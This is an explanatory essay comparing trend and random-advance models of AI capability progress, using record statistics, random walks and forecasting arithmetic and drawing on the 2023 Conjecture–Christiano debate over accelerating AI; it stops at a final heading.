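# Does AI progress follow a trend in time or a series of random advances?

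## The question and where it came from

Charts of artificial intelligence (AI) capability against time are often close to a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic, and forecasters extend such lines to estimate when AI systems will reach a higher level. Two processes could produce the line. Capability might follow a trend that depends only on the date, with individual systems landing a little above or below it. Or separate advances might arrive at random and accumulate, with no underlying trend. The two accounts give much the same forecast while new systems land near the line, but their forecasts differ once a system lands far from it.

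Suppose the best score on some test has doubled about once a year. The trend line puts this year's best score at 64, and a forecaster extends it to predict 4,096 in six years. Then a new system scores 256, two doublings above the line. Should the forecaster now expect 4,096 in four years, because only four doublings remain, or still in six, because the new system was an outlier and the field's pace has not otherwise changed?

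### Frontier, advance and drift

The *frontier* is the best value that any system has reached on a chosen measure by a given date. If five systems appear in turn with scores of 10, 20, 15, 80 and 60, the frontier is 10, 20, 20, 80 and 80. It never falls, because a lower score doesn't replace the record. An *advance* is an event that raises the frontier. This series has two advances after the first system, from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 80.

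The *size* of an advance is its proportional gain, measured in doublings. Going from 20 to 80 multiplies the frontier by four, which is two doublings. Going from 1,000 to 1,060 adds the same sixty points but is less than a tenth of a doubling. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the new frontier and the old one, so the sizes of successive advances can be added. Going from 10 to 20 is one doubling and going from 20 to 80 is two, so going from 10 to 80 is three.

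Anyone who draws the frontier from real data has to make some choices. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used about 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components to follow attributes such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year they took the 99th percentile of the listed values rather than the single top product, which would be a stricter reading of "best", and they set the frontier at the highest such figure to date. Where a lower number is better, they used the 1st percentile and reversed the sign so that every improvement is a rise. They counted a rise as an advance only if it exceeded 0.10 in base-10 logarithms, which is a gain of about 1.26 times, or a third of a doubling. With a lower cut-off, they would have counted more advances, including smaller ones, in the same records.

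On a logarithmic scale, equal vertical distances represent equal ratios. The step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000, so steady doubling makes a straight line. The slope of that line is the *drift*, the average gain per unit of time. The *doubling time* is how long one doubling takes, so a drift of three doublings a year means a doubling time of four months.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) scores AI models on a single capability scale with its own units, and gives a drift of 0.55 units a year. That pace corresponds roughly to a doubling every five months in a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The paper's forecast extends the scores of models that led the field at their release. Three years at 0.55 add 1.65 units, for a score of about 4.4 by October 2028. The paper describes this extrapolation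 as naive because it ignores what drives the trend and would be wrong if the drivers changed.

A *threshold* is a fixed level, such as the score of 4,096 above, and the forecaster wants to know when scores will reach it. The simplest forecast divides the remaining distance by the drift, so six doublings at one a year take six years. The *surprise* in a new result is the difference between that result and the forecast made just before it, which in the example is two doublings. The next forecast depends on how the forecaster treats those two doublings.

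### The two models in words

In the *trend model*, the expected quality of a new system depends only on the date. Individual systems fall above or below that expected value, and an unusually good one has no effect on those that follow. Spring temperatures behave roughly like this: a very warm day in April doesn't change the forecast for July. The system that scored 256 sets a record, but the next systems will probably be close to the trend line, well below 256, and the record may stand for about two years until ordinary systems catch up. The forecast for 4,096 stays at six years. A careful forecaster would refit the line to include the new point, but one point among many would change its level or slope only a little, if at all.

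In the *random-advance model*, there is a small chance each day that an advance arrives. Its size is also random, and it lasts because later work builds on it. Progress is like a savings account that receives deposits at irregular times. An unexpectedly large deposit stays in the balance, so the owner reaches any given sum sooner. If four advances arrive in an average year and each adds a quarter of a doubling on average, the average growth, or drift, is one doubling a year. Over a long stretch, the frontier can look much like a line even though nothing holds it to one. If the frontier jumps to 256, it continues from there, and the forecast time to reach 4,096 shortens to four years.

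An advance is "random" here if nobody, including the researchers who made it, could have predicted its timing or size. The researchers may still have been working to a plan.

### The exchange of February 2023

The two models entered the discussion of AI through an argument about what safety researchers should work on. On 15 February 2023, the AI-safety company Conjecture published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post addressed to people who see a more than 10% chance that unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) will lead to catastrophe. AGI is a system with abilities as broad as a person's, and it is unaligned if it pursues aims its makers did not intend. Conjecture argued that, for people who see this much risk, speeding up public progress towards AGI is plainly bad, and that any exception needs far stronger evidence than people usually offer.

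Conjecture criticized two arguments for making exceptions, and illustrated both with passages by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. The first is that work which advances capabilities does little harm if others would soon have done it anyway. Christiano had written this about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The second concerns *overhangs*, abilities that existing systems could already show if somebody drew them out. Christiano had argued that leaving an overhang in place lets people go on underestimating AI, which makes progress slower now but "faster and more abrupt" when they find out.

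Conjecture countered the first argument with a hypothetical graph of capability growing exponentially. A second curve, raised slightly at an early date, reached a red line marking the first "lethal" AGI much sooner than the original curve. In the comments under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that the "small" increase in the drawing amounted to a third to a half of all the time left before catastrophe. He asked Conjecture to write down equations with numbers in them. Conjecture answered that the graph was only there to remind people of compounding, and that equations would be a poor use of its time because nobody had a detailed enough model of progress. Several commenters thought the graph was wrong about exponential growth magnifying an early gain, which is a question arithmetic can settle.

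A more concrete disagreement was about chain-of-thought prompting, which means having a language model write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture said that a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that runs on language models, knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and that the delay "drastically" slowed progress. On this account, the technique could have spread earlier or later, and the advances after it would have shifted too. Christiano thought the delay had barely slowed progress. He said that people in the laboratories had discussed the idea many times, and that it caught on about when models became good enough to benefit from it. In his view, the growing ability of the models would have brought it into use anyway.

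Christiano then stated his general view that "faster AI progress now tends to lead to slower AI progress later." He thought it plausible that making AI look a year better today would bring later milestones forward by only half a year, because much of what drives progress takes time, including growing investment, improving computing, training people for the field and building products. Better-looking AI can speed these up, but not by the full year. He also imagined that someone had built GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in 2010. He guessed that the field would then have reached its early 2023 level in about 2018, so the ten-year lead would have shrunk to about five.

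Christiano needed the number to weigh time lost now against time gained later. If the world loses a year now and gets back half a year later, and time close to the danger is worth twice as much for safety work, the loss and the gain cancel out. He still thought that by 2023 faster progress was probably harmful on balance, but less harmful than an estimate that ignored this effect would suggest. Conjecture agreed that progress had at some point turned from helpful to harmful, but would have put the turn at GPT-2, one model earlier than Christiano did. Its deeper objection was that Christiano treated the field's course as inevitable. Conjecture thought that very large language models had come to dominate by historical accident, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew attention to scale, and that the field could have developed quite differently.

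Richard Korzekwa, the director of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, turned this into a question about data in his reply. His best guess was that Christiano was right, but he saw reasons for caution in the record of other technologies. He described preliminary, unpublished work at AI Impacts that compared two simple models of progress. In the trend model, quality is drawn from a distribution that moves with the date, and in the random-advance model, advances of random size come at random times. Korzekwa did not believe that either model describes reality. He leaned towards a third, in which the field draws its advances from a limited stock and does not put them back. AI Impacts had picked the first two because many people seem to reason as if one or the other were true, and because they looked easy to check informally against data on AI and other technologies.

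His framing places Christiano's guess of one-half on a scale from zero to one. Suppose a system arrives a year earlier than expected. Later thresholds would then arrive no earlier under the trend model, a full year earlier under the random-advance model, and half a year earlier under Christiano's guess. The share of the surprise that persists is its *permanent effect*, which one can try to measure, unlike most of what the two sides had been arguing about.

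### What depends on the answer

The question matters most directly for forecasts, because two forecasters who have seen the same data and agree about the drift can still make different predictions. If a model scored 0.55 units above the trend line on the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which is a year's worth of progress, a forecaster who holds the trend model would leave the expected score for October 2028 at about 4.4. One who holds the random-advance model would raise it to about 4.95 and expect every later threshold to be reached a year earlier.

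The answer also affects how much harm or good anyone does by speeding AI up or slowing it down. Conjecture warned that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration, these "would quickly add up". They do add up in the random-advance model, where each one has a lasting effect, but not in the trend model, where the effects are temporary. Similarly, a one-year pause would delay every later threshold by a year if advances accumulate. If quality instead follows the date, the first systems after the pause would return to the old trend line, leaving no lasting delay.

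In the trend model, the date stands in for things that grow along with it, such as chip production, spending and the number of trained people. Nobody thinks capability would keep rising on schedule if all work stopped. A pause in releases that leaves all of these growing is therefore very different from one that halts them too. Evidence about the effects of lucky discoveries does not automatically apply to deliberate interventions.

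For someone who only follows the news, the question comes up with each release and again in the quiet period afterwards. If a full year passes after the score of 256 without a new record, a forecaster using the trend model still expects 4,096 on the original date, now five years away, because the trend line has been catching up with 256. A forecaster using the random-advance model had expected 4,096 four years after the jump, and now pushes that date back by a year. If a second year passes without a record, the trend line reaches 256. Both forecasters then expect 4,096 to take four more doublings, so they predict the same date.

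## The two models stated exactly

Both models are simplest for the base-2 logarithm of a score. In the trend model, a system that appears at time *t* has a log score of

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *e*

Here *a* is the level of the trend line at the start, *b* is the drift in doublings a year, and *e* is the scatter, a random amount that averages zero. Each new system's *e* is independent of the values for earlier systems. A system scores twice what the line gives for its date if its *e* is 1, and half if its *e* is −1.

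Korzekwa sketched a slightly different version of this model, in which the raw score follows a bell curve around an exponential trend. If the curve's width stays fixed, luck matters less as the score grows. Scatter as large as the score at the start is under 2% of the score after six doublings. If the scatter is on the logarithmic scale instead, the chance that a system is twice as good as expected is the same in the tenth year as in the first.

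### How long an outlier stays on top

On a chart, the frontier is a staircase, and the formula gives the length of the flat stretch that follows an unusually good system.

Suppose the drift is one doubling a year, four systems appear each year, and the scatter follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a doubling, so that about two-thirds of systems land within half a doubling of the line. A system that scored 256 when the line stood at 64 has an *e* of 2. After *u* years the line has risen by *u* doublings, so a new system beats that record if its *e* is above 2 − *u*. After one year, it needs an *e* above 1, and about one system in 44 scores that far above the line. After eighteen months, it needs an *e* above 0.5, which about one in six systems has. After two years, it only needs to be above the line, and half of systems are.

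Multiplying the odds for successive systems gives the record a 97% chance of surviving one year, 76% for eighteen months and 26% for two years. With twelve systems a year instead of four, there are more chances for a lucky one, and the record has probably fallen by nineteen months. Ordinary systems keep improving at their usual pace while the record stands, but a chart of the best score doesn't show this because they score below the record.

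### Records in improving populations

Statisticians have studied this pattern of records in sport. If there is no trend and *n* systems are equally good on average, each is equally likely to be the best, so the newest has a 1/*n* chance of setting a record. The hundredth system has a 1% chance, and a run of a hundred contains only about five records, counting the first.

Olympic records fall much more often than that. *Records in a changing world* (Krug) describes two attempts to explain why. In 1975, M. C. K. Yang supposed that the number of athletes grew from one Games to the next while their average ability stayed the same. If their number grows by a factor *g* each time, the chance of a new record in an event approaches (*g* − 1)/*g*. Yang estimated *g* at about 1.08, which gives one record in every 13 or 14 Games, and concluded that the population was growing too slowly to explain the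 results. Rocco Ballerini and Sidney Resnick then supposed that the athletes improve by a constant amount each time. Their model of an "improving population" is the trend model with systems at equal intervals. *Records in the presence of a linear trend* (Ballerini and Resnick, 1987) proves limit theorems for the frequency, timing and values of records in such a series, and illustrates them with times for the 400 and 800 metre races.

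Let *c* be the drift per system. With one doubling a year and four systems a year, *c* is a quarter of a doubling. The newest system has a head start of *c* over the one before it, 2*c* over the one before that, and so on. It sets a record if its own scatter plus the head start exceeds the scatter of every earlier system. Over all the values *x* that its scatter could take, the chance is

*p* = ∫ *f*(*x*) · *F*(*x* + *c*) · *F*(*x* + 2*c*) · *F*(*x* + 3*c*) ⋯ d*x*

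where *f*(*x*) is the probability density of the scatter at *x* and *F*(*x*) is the chance that the scatter is below *x*. Systems from long ago are so far behind that their factors are almost exactly one. The chance of a record therefore settles at a constant level instead of shrinking towards zero, provided that the scatter has a finite average. Where outliers are so extreme that it has none, the trend hardly matters in the long run, as Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, showed. Scatter that wild would be extraordinary on a logarithmic scale, where even a thousandfold gain is only ten doublings.

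For most kinds of scatter nobody has an exact solution of the integral. The exception is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail. It is a reasonable choice for AI, because the best of many independent tries often has roughly this distribution, and a laboratory may release only the best of many training runs. The chance that a new system sets a record is then

*p* = 1 − exp(−*c*/*w*)

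where *w* measures the width of the scatter and exp is the exponential function. A standard deviation of half a doubling corresponds to a *w* of 0.39. With four systems a year, 47% of them set a record, which makes about 1.9 advances a year with an average size of just over half a doubling. If the scatter is twice as wide, only 27% of systems set a record, and the average advance is about 0.9 of a doubling. The drift is the same in both cases. Wider scatter makes the steps of the staircase larger and less frequent.

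Releasing twelve systems a year instead of four raises the number of advances only from 1.9 to 2.3 a year, and no release rate produces more than about 2.6 at this drift and scatter. The frontier stays near the trend line. With Gumbel scatter and four systems a year, it is on average about 0.3 of a doubling above the line, with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the same as for a single system. The standard deviation is no larger after ten years than after two, because the luck of old systems stops affecting the frontier as the trend line rises past them.

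The gaps between records and the sizes of the steps also converge to limiting distributions, which *On records and related processes for sequences with trends* (Borovkov, 1999) derives. So the trend model, too, produces a staircase with steps of irregular height at irregular intervals. Someone who concludes from such a chart that progress comes in separate leaps may be looking at scatter around a line.

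Without a trend, a record at one step does not change the probability of a record at the next. Under a trend, the effect depends on the scatter, as Wergen, Franke and Krug (2011) found in *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables*. They divided the probability of records at two successive steps by the product of the two separate probabilities, a ratio that equals one if the events are independent. The ratio is below one for scatter from an ordinary bell curve, so a second record is less likely right after a first, and above one for scatter with very heavy tails, so a second record is more likely. With Gumbel scatter the ratio is exactly one at any drift. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, wrote that it was still unclear why records should ever become more frequent after a record.

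Even with Gumbel scatter, the independence covers only whether records happen. Once a record's height is known, the earlier arithmetic applies, so a record far above the line takes longer to beat than one just above it.

### The random-advance model

In the random-advance model there is no line to catch up with. The log frontier after *T* years is its starting level plus the sizes of all the advances since:

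*Y*(*T*) = *Y*(0) + *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₙ

The number of advances, *n*, is random. Advances arrive at an average rate of *r* a year, with the same small chance of one at every moment, no matter how long ago the last one came. Their sizes, *D*, are independent of one another and of the arrival times, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*.

The average gain after *T* years is the average number of advances times their average size, or *rmT*, so the drift is *rm*. Six advances a year that average a sixth of a doubling give a drift of one doubling a year, the same as in the trend example.

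The variance of the gain has two sources. If the number of advances were known to be *n*, the gain would still vary because the sizes do. Variances of independent amounts add, so this contributes *ns*², or *rTs*² on average. The number of advances varies as well. With a constant chance at every moment, its variance equals its mean, *rT*. Each advance more or less moves the expected gain by *m*, so the variation in number contributes *rTm*². Together they make

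variance of the gain = *rT*(*m*² + *s*²)

The standard deviation is the square root of this. Divided by the average gain, it gives the relative spread:

relative spread = √(1 + *s*²/*m*²) ÷ √(*rT*)

The denominator is the square root of the expected number of advances, so quadrupling that number halves the relative spread. The sizes of advances often roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which larger advances are rarer. Its standard deviation equals its mean, so the relative spread is √(2/*rT*). With six advances a year, the spread is 58% of the average gain after one year and 18% after ten. The table below compares other cases, all with the same drift.

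| Advances a year | Sizes | Relative spread after 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | exponential | 29% | 9% |
| 6 | all equal | 41% | 13% |
| 6 | exponential | 58% | 18% |
| 6 | standard deviation three times the mean | 129% | 41% |
| 1 | exponential | 141% | 45% |

If advances average six a year and their sizes are exponentially distributed, the frontier rises by an average of ten doublings in a decade, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Progress in one year can be twice that in another by chance alone, yet the ten-year chart looks fairly straight. The decade's largest advance is typically about 0.8 of a doubling, or more than nine months of average progress, because the largest of sixty exponentially distributed sizes is on average 4.7 times the mean.

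In the random-advance model, the absolute spread still grows, from 0.6 of a doubling after one year to 1.8 after ten, while in the trend model with Gumbel scatter it stays at half a doubling. This difference is hard to use to tell the models apart, because the true trend line, if there is one, is unknown, and forecasters can only fit a line to the history that happened. If a forecaster draws a line between the first and last points of a ten-year chart, the frontier at the midpoint is typically 0.9 of a doubling from the line in the random-advance model and 0.6 in the trend model. On a chart ten doublings tall, few people would see the difference. A straight line on a logarithmic chart is therefore very weak evidence that progress follows a trend.

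Long flat stretches are more informative if advances are frequent. With six advances a year, the chance of two particular years without any is about one in 160,000. With one a year, the chance is 14%, so the two-year pause that the trend model produces after a large outlier would be unremarkable.

The random-advance model is closely related to the random walk with drift, which moves by a fixed average plus a random amount in each period and can also fall. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) fits a random walk to the costs of 53 technologies and shows that its formula is very similar to a trend's. In both, the logarithm after *t* periods is a starting value, plus drift times *t*, plus a random term. That term is only the latest random amount for the trend, but the sum of all the random amounts since the start for the walk. Over periods long enough to contain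 many advances, the random-advance model behaves like a random walk with a drift of *rm* and a variance of *r*(*m*² + *s*²) a year.

Counting records does not settle the matter either, because a steady supply of them is compatible with a trend, a random walk and the random-advance model, in which every advance is a record by definition. *Record statistics for biased random walks, with an application to financial data* (2011) shows that a walk with upward drift sets records at a rate that levels off above zero. When the average step is small compared with the random part, and that part follows a bell curve, the rate is about 1.39 times the average step divided by the standard deviation, a result that *Skewness tunes the small-drift record rate of random walks and Lévy flights* (2026) places in a longer line of work. If the average step is a tenth of the standard deviation, about 14% of steps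 reach a new high.

### A limited stock of advances

In the random-advance model, the next advance doesn't depend on what researchers have already found. The thousandth is as easy to find as the first, and as large on average. In Korzekwa's preferred alternative, researchers draw from a limited stock of possible advances, so each success leaves less to find.

A simple version has *K* possible advances, each with the same chance *q* a year of being the next thing somebody finds. After *n* successes, *K* − *n* remain, and new ones arrive at a rate of *q*(*K* − *n*). If their average size is *m*, the average gain after *T* years is

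*Km*(1 − exp(−*qT*))

This curve starts almost straight and bends towards a ceiling of *Km*. If there are sixty possible advances and *q* is 0.1, the field initially finds them at a rate of six a year. After ten years it has found about 38 on average, and the rate has dropped to 2.2 a year.

The gain from a lucky advance also fades in this model, because the advance comes out of the stock and somebody might have found it later anyway. The chance that nobody would otherwise have found it after *t* years is exp(−*qt*). In the example, about 90% of the extra gain remains after one year and 37% after ten, which places this model between the other two.

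AI Impacts did not examine this third model, because the trends it was studying were not slowing down. That doesn't rule the model out, since growing effort can hide a shrinking stock. To keep finding six advances a year, the field in the example needs twice its original search effort when half the stock is gone, and ten times when nine-tenths is gone. Its chart could be straight for most of a decade and then bend sharply once effort could no longer grow fast enough.

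The ideas in the stock can differ in size. Large ideas may tend to come early, because more people look for them and there are more ways to stumble on them. The average size of new ideas then falls along with the rate of discovery. One idea can also lead to others and refill the stock, which would bring the model closer to the random-advance model again.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) presents a version with very few items. Its model is the sum of two components, one for base language models and one for reasoning, the training of models to work through a problem before answering. Each component grows quickly, starts to slow at an inflection point, and then levels off. The fit places the inflection point for base models just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and projects that reasoning will pass its own "in the near future".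 Capability would then level off unless another breakthrough of similar size arrived.

The paper acknowledges that this conclusion follows from its model, which assumes a plateau without new breakthroughs. It judged the fit on the same small set of systems it used to estimate the curves, so the fit shows that two saturating waves can describe the past, but not that the second is about to level off. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (September 2026) says that capability has improved predictably with computation and training data for six years, in a trend that is "steady rather than sudden", but accepts that the trend might stop. If there is a stock of large ideas, a forecaster would most want to know its size, but a fit to the ideas already found gives little information about it.

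### Many small advances or a few large ones

People often attribute smooth progress to a steady cause and jumps to rare discoveries. More precisely, the formula for the relative spread implies that progress is smooth if there are many advances and their sizes are not too unequal. The ratio *s*/*m* measures how unequal they are, or how *lumpy* progress is. Six advances a year whose sizes have a standard deviation three times their mean give as uneven a total as 0.6 equal advances a year, because a few large ones make up most of the total.

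Ryan Greenblatt, an AI-safety researcher, found smooth progress in AI puzzling. Machine learning seemed to him to have had relatively few important advances, each of which should have produced a jump, yet performance in many areas rose quite consistently. He considered several explanations. Different people may improve many parts of a product at the same time, as he imagined was true of aircraft, so that good and bad luck average out. There may be many discoveries that each matter little. Or performance may depend on what the people in a field know, and they may learn at a steady rate.

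These explanations all fit the same smooth chart, but they favour different models. Many parts and many small discoveries both make *r* large in the random-advance model. The total is smooth, but every gain lasts, so a lucky year puts the field permanently ahead. Steadily growing knowledge is closer to the trend model, since a single impressive system wouldn't change how fast people learn.

Greenblatt doubted that current AI has many parts the way an aircraft does, because model designs are fairly uniform and not very complicated. But a model also depends on hardware, optimized code, methods for running thousands of chips together, and many training settings. If one team makes the chips 20% faster and another makes the code 20% faster, the gains multiply, so they add on a logarithmic scale. With 25 independent contributions of equal size and variability, the relative spread of the total is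 a fifth of that of a single contribution. The averaging works less well if all the parts depend on one thing, such as the supply of chips, because a shortage then holds them all back at once.

The variance depends on the square of each advance, so an improvement a tenth as large as another adds a tenth as much to the average gain but only a hundredth as much to the variance. Suppose that half of a drift of one doubling a year comes from many tiny improvements that nobody records separately, and the other half from three advances a year with exponentially distributed sizes averaging a sixth of a doubling. The tiny improvements contribute an almost perfectly steady slope, and the spread after ten years falls from 1.8 doublings to 1.3. M'Hamdi and Jeong's cut-off of a third of a doubling would miss these tiny improvements, so even a long list of the breakthroughs above it can leave out much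 of the progress.

Robin Hanson, an economist, has argued for years that most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small innovations. That is his reading of the research, and he thinks computer science has been no exception so far. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, disagreed with him, arguing that AI progress could come in jumps large enough for one project to pull far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using human knowledge of how to play well, and became stronger than earlier versions.

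Hanson answered with an analogy to earthquakes. One large earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how common large earthquakes are, because the usual distribution already includes a few. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. In the terms used here, one large advance is a single draw from the distribution of sizes, so it provides little evidence about *s*/*m* or *r* unless it is far larger than that distribution makes plausible.

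Hanson also proposed a test using citations. If larger advances attract more citations, a field with unusually lumpy progress should have unusually unequal citation counts. Earlier research had found that the distribution of citations has nearly the same shape in most fields once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson expected recent machine learning to look the same. He acknowledged that citations might follow the rank of an advance within its field rather than its size, in which case the counts would have the same shape however lumpy progress was. He thought that unlikely and wanted to see evidence for it. However, citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, so a dataset can collect thousands without raising any score, and an engineering trick that raises scores collects none if a company keeps it secret.

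The first atomic bomb is the standard counterexample. Before 1945, many separate improvements in physics and engineering did not increase the largest nuclear explosion anyone could produce. When the last of them was in place, the yield jumped from zero to about 22 kilotons of TNT, even though the work had been gradual. Lumpiness therefore depends on the measure as well as on the research. A test that gives credit only when several abilities work together will show larger advances than one that gives credit for each.

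### What the date stands for

One objection to the trend model is that the passage of time doesn't itself improve AI, and successive language models may improve for entirely different reasons. GPT-3 improved on earlier systems mainly through scale, GPT-3.5 added training on people's judgements, and o1 added reasoning. METR, a group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, published a well-known chart of its results. Some readers found it almost uncanny that such different systems lay near a line when plotted against release date.

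The date only stands in for growing inputs, though, and the model can use one of them directly. Let *x*(*t*) be the logarithm of some input, such as the computing power used in training, and suppose that

*y* = *α* + *βx*(*t*) + *e*

where *α* is a constant and *β* is the number of doublings in the score for each doubling of the input. If the input itself grows by *h* doublings a year, then *x* rises in a straight line, and so does the expected log score, with a drift of *βh*. The calendar predicts well for as long as *h* is constant. If the input grows half as fast, the drift halves, and six doublings that would have taken six years take twelve.

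*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies this reasoning to the length of task that models can complete. It assumes that the ratio between growth in task length and growth in computing will stay the same as in the past. It takes the past ratio from OpenAI, the company with the most data on both, and the future growth of computing from OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030. Computing grows more slowly in those forecasts, so milestones come later than a straight line through the past would put them, and the most distant ones are delayed the most. Taken literally, the rule gives no progress once computing stops growing, because it counts better methods only so far as they arrive together with more computing.

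A growing number of attempts can also produce a trend, even if the attempts do not get better on average. Yang's model of a growing population and Ballerini and Resnick's model of an improving one are equivalent when the scatter follows a Gumbel distribution. If the number of attempts in each period grows by a factor *g*, the best of them improves by *w* times the natural logarithm of *g*, and Yang's (*g* − 1)/*g* equals 1 − exp(−*c*/*w*). If the number of experiments across laboratories grew by the same factor each year, the frontier would therefore rise in a straight line, even though an exceptional result would not help the next experiment. But the effect is small. With the scatter in the earlier example, doubling the number of attempts every year gives a drift of only 0.27 of a doubling a year, and a drift of a full doubling requires thirteen times as many attempts each year. As Yang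 found for the Olympics, greater numbers alone are unlikely to explain the results.

Belief in a trend can itself guide progress. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became a target for the semiconductor industry, and companies planned their products around it. A firm ahead of such a schedule can ease off, and one behind it has a reason to spend more, which brings results back towards the trend.

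None of this shows that the line for AI is a real trend. The random-advance model describes different causes that happen to add up at a steady average rate, and people who tried other measures and found no neat line may never have published the results. Luck can also affect the inputs. If an impressive system attracts investors whose money pays for more computing, the surprise raises *x*(*t*) itself and its effect lasts. A chip shortage would have a lasting effect in the other direction.

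Gouet, López and Sanz (2015) analysed a model of this mixed kind in *Records from stationary observations subject to a random trend*. Each observation in their model is the sum of a wandering trend and separate scatter. For AI, the trend would include discoveries and investment that later systems build on, and the scatter would be whatever was peculiar to one system, such as a lucky training run or a test that happened to suit it. When a new system scores two doublings above the forecast, the score alone doesn't show how much of the surprise came from each part.

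## What one large advance does to the date of a later threshold

The forecast date depends on how much of the surprise lasts. In the example, the system scored 256, two doublings above a line that doubles every year. The threshold of 4,096 is six years away if none of the surprise lasts and four if all of it does. A forecaster who expects part of it to last will choose a date in between.

### One scale for both models

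An equation that Farmer and Lafond applied to technology costs covers all these cases:

*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − 1) = *μ* + *v*(*t*) + *θv*(*t* − 1)

The left side is the change in the log score over one year. On the right, *μ* is the drift, *v*(*t*) is this year's surprise and *v*(*t* − 1) is last year's. The number *θ* (theta) sets how last year's surprise affects this year's change.

Suppose a surprise puts this year's score two doublings above what was expected, and no other surprises follow. Next year the log score changes by one doubling of drift plus 2*θ* doublings. After that the surprise drops out of the equation, so the log score stays 2 + 2*θ* doublings above the old line. The permanent effect is 1 + *θ* times the size of the surprise.

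If *θ* is −1, the score loses next year whatever it gained from this year's surprise. This is the trend model, because subtracting last year's score, *a* + *b*(*t* − 1) + *e*(*t* − 1), from this year's, *a* + *bt* + *e*(*t*), leaves *b* + *e*(*t*) − *e*(*t* − 1), which is the equation above with *θ* at −1. If *θ* is 0, the whole surprise stays in the score permanently, as in a random walk. Christiano's guess that half of a gain lasts corresponds to a *θ* of −0.5. The last row of the table uses 0.63, Farmer and Lafond's estimate for technology costs.

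| *θ* | Share of the surprise that lasts | Lasting lead over the old line | Years until 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | none | 0 doublings | 6 |
| −0.5 | half | 1 doubling | 5 |
| 0 | all | 2 doublings | 4 |
| 0.63 | 163% | 3.26 doublings | 2.7 |

A share above 100% means that more gains tend to follow an unexpected one. Other teams may take up a new method and get more out of it than its inventors did. Yearly averaging can also push the share above 100%, because an advance in October raises that year's average by only a quarter of its size and the rest shows up in the next year's figure. Farmer and Lafond point out that many of their yearly figures are averages over the year.

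Values between −1 and 0 fit the mixed case, in which each score combines a wandering underlying level with scatter peculiar to one system. The forecaster cannot see the two parts of a surprise but may know how large each usually is. If the yearly shocks to the underlying level have *R* times the variance of the scatter, and both follow bell curves, the best estimate after a long history is that a share *K* of any surprise will last, where

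*K*² ÷ (1 − *K*) = *R*

If the lasting shocks have a tenth of the variance of the scatter, 27% of the surprise lasts. The share is 50% if they have half the variance, and 62% if the variances are equal. It is above 50% when the variances are equal because the forecaster was also unsure of the earlier underlying level, and the new score helps to correct that estimate.

These shares are averages over many surprises. A single surprise may last entirely or vanish, and a forecaster who knows why a system scored so well can predict which is more likely better than by using the average.

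### When the surprise changes the estimated drift

So far the forecaster has known the drift. In practice, people estimate it from past scores, including the surprising one. Suppose the forecaster has eleven yearly scores. The first ten are exactly on the line, and the eleventh is two doublings above it.

A forecaster who uses the trend model fits a new line by least squares. The outlier raises the average of the eleven scores by 2/11, or 0.18 of a doubling. It also makes the line steeper, because it comes at the end of the series, five years after the middle year. The slope rises by the outlier's size times its distance from the middle year, divided by the sum of all eleven years' squared distances from the middle year, which is 2 × 5 ÷ 110, or 0.091 doublings a year. At the latest date, the new line is therefore 0.18 + 5 × 0.091 = 0.64 of a doubling above the old one. The threshold is then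 5.36 doublings above the new line, which reaches it in 4.9 years instead of six at 1.091 doublings a year.

Under the random walk, the estimated drift is the average of the ten yearly changes. Nine of them are one doubling each and the last is three, so the average is 1.2 doublings a year. At that rate, the four remaining doublings take 3.3 years instead of the four they would take at one doubling a year.

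A small error in the drift matters more for distant thresholds, as the same calculation shows for a threshold seventeen doublings above the line.

| Forecast | Threshold 6 doublings up | Threshold 17 doublings up |
|---|---|---|
| Trend model, drift known | 6 years | 17 years |
| Trend model, refitted | 4.9 years | 15 years |
| Random walk, drift known | 4 years | 15 years |
| Random walk, refitted | 3.3 years | 12.5 years |

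For the distant threshold, refitting the trend line brings the date forward by two years, exactly as much as a random walk with a known drift does. The size of a forecaster's revision is therefore a poor guide to whether they believe in a trend or a random walk, since someone who firmly believes in a trend can still move a distant date by as many years as the jump gained.

More frequent data reduce the effect of one large advance only under the trend model. With quarterly scores over the same ten years, and again only the last one off the line, the refitted trend gives a wait of 5.7 years, because forty ordinary scores now outweigh the outlier. The random walk still gives 3.3 years, because its estimated drift is the total rise divided by the total time, whatever the scores in between. Only a longer history reduces the advance's effect on that estimate. Twenty years of data would give a drift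 of 1.1 and a wait of 3.6 years.

Farmer and Lafond split the error of a random-walk forecast in the same way. One part is the error in the estimated drift, multiplied by the number of years ahead, and the other is the sum of the surprises in those years. If the forecaster has *m* past changes and looks *τ* years ahead, the first part has variance *τ*²/*m* and the second has variance *τ*, in units of the variance of one year's surprise. With ten past changes and four years to go, the variances are 1.6 and 4, so future surprises are the larger source of error. At ten years the two are equal, and beyond that the error in the drift is larger.

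### The date of the line and the date of the first system

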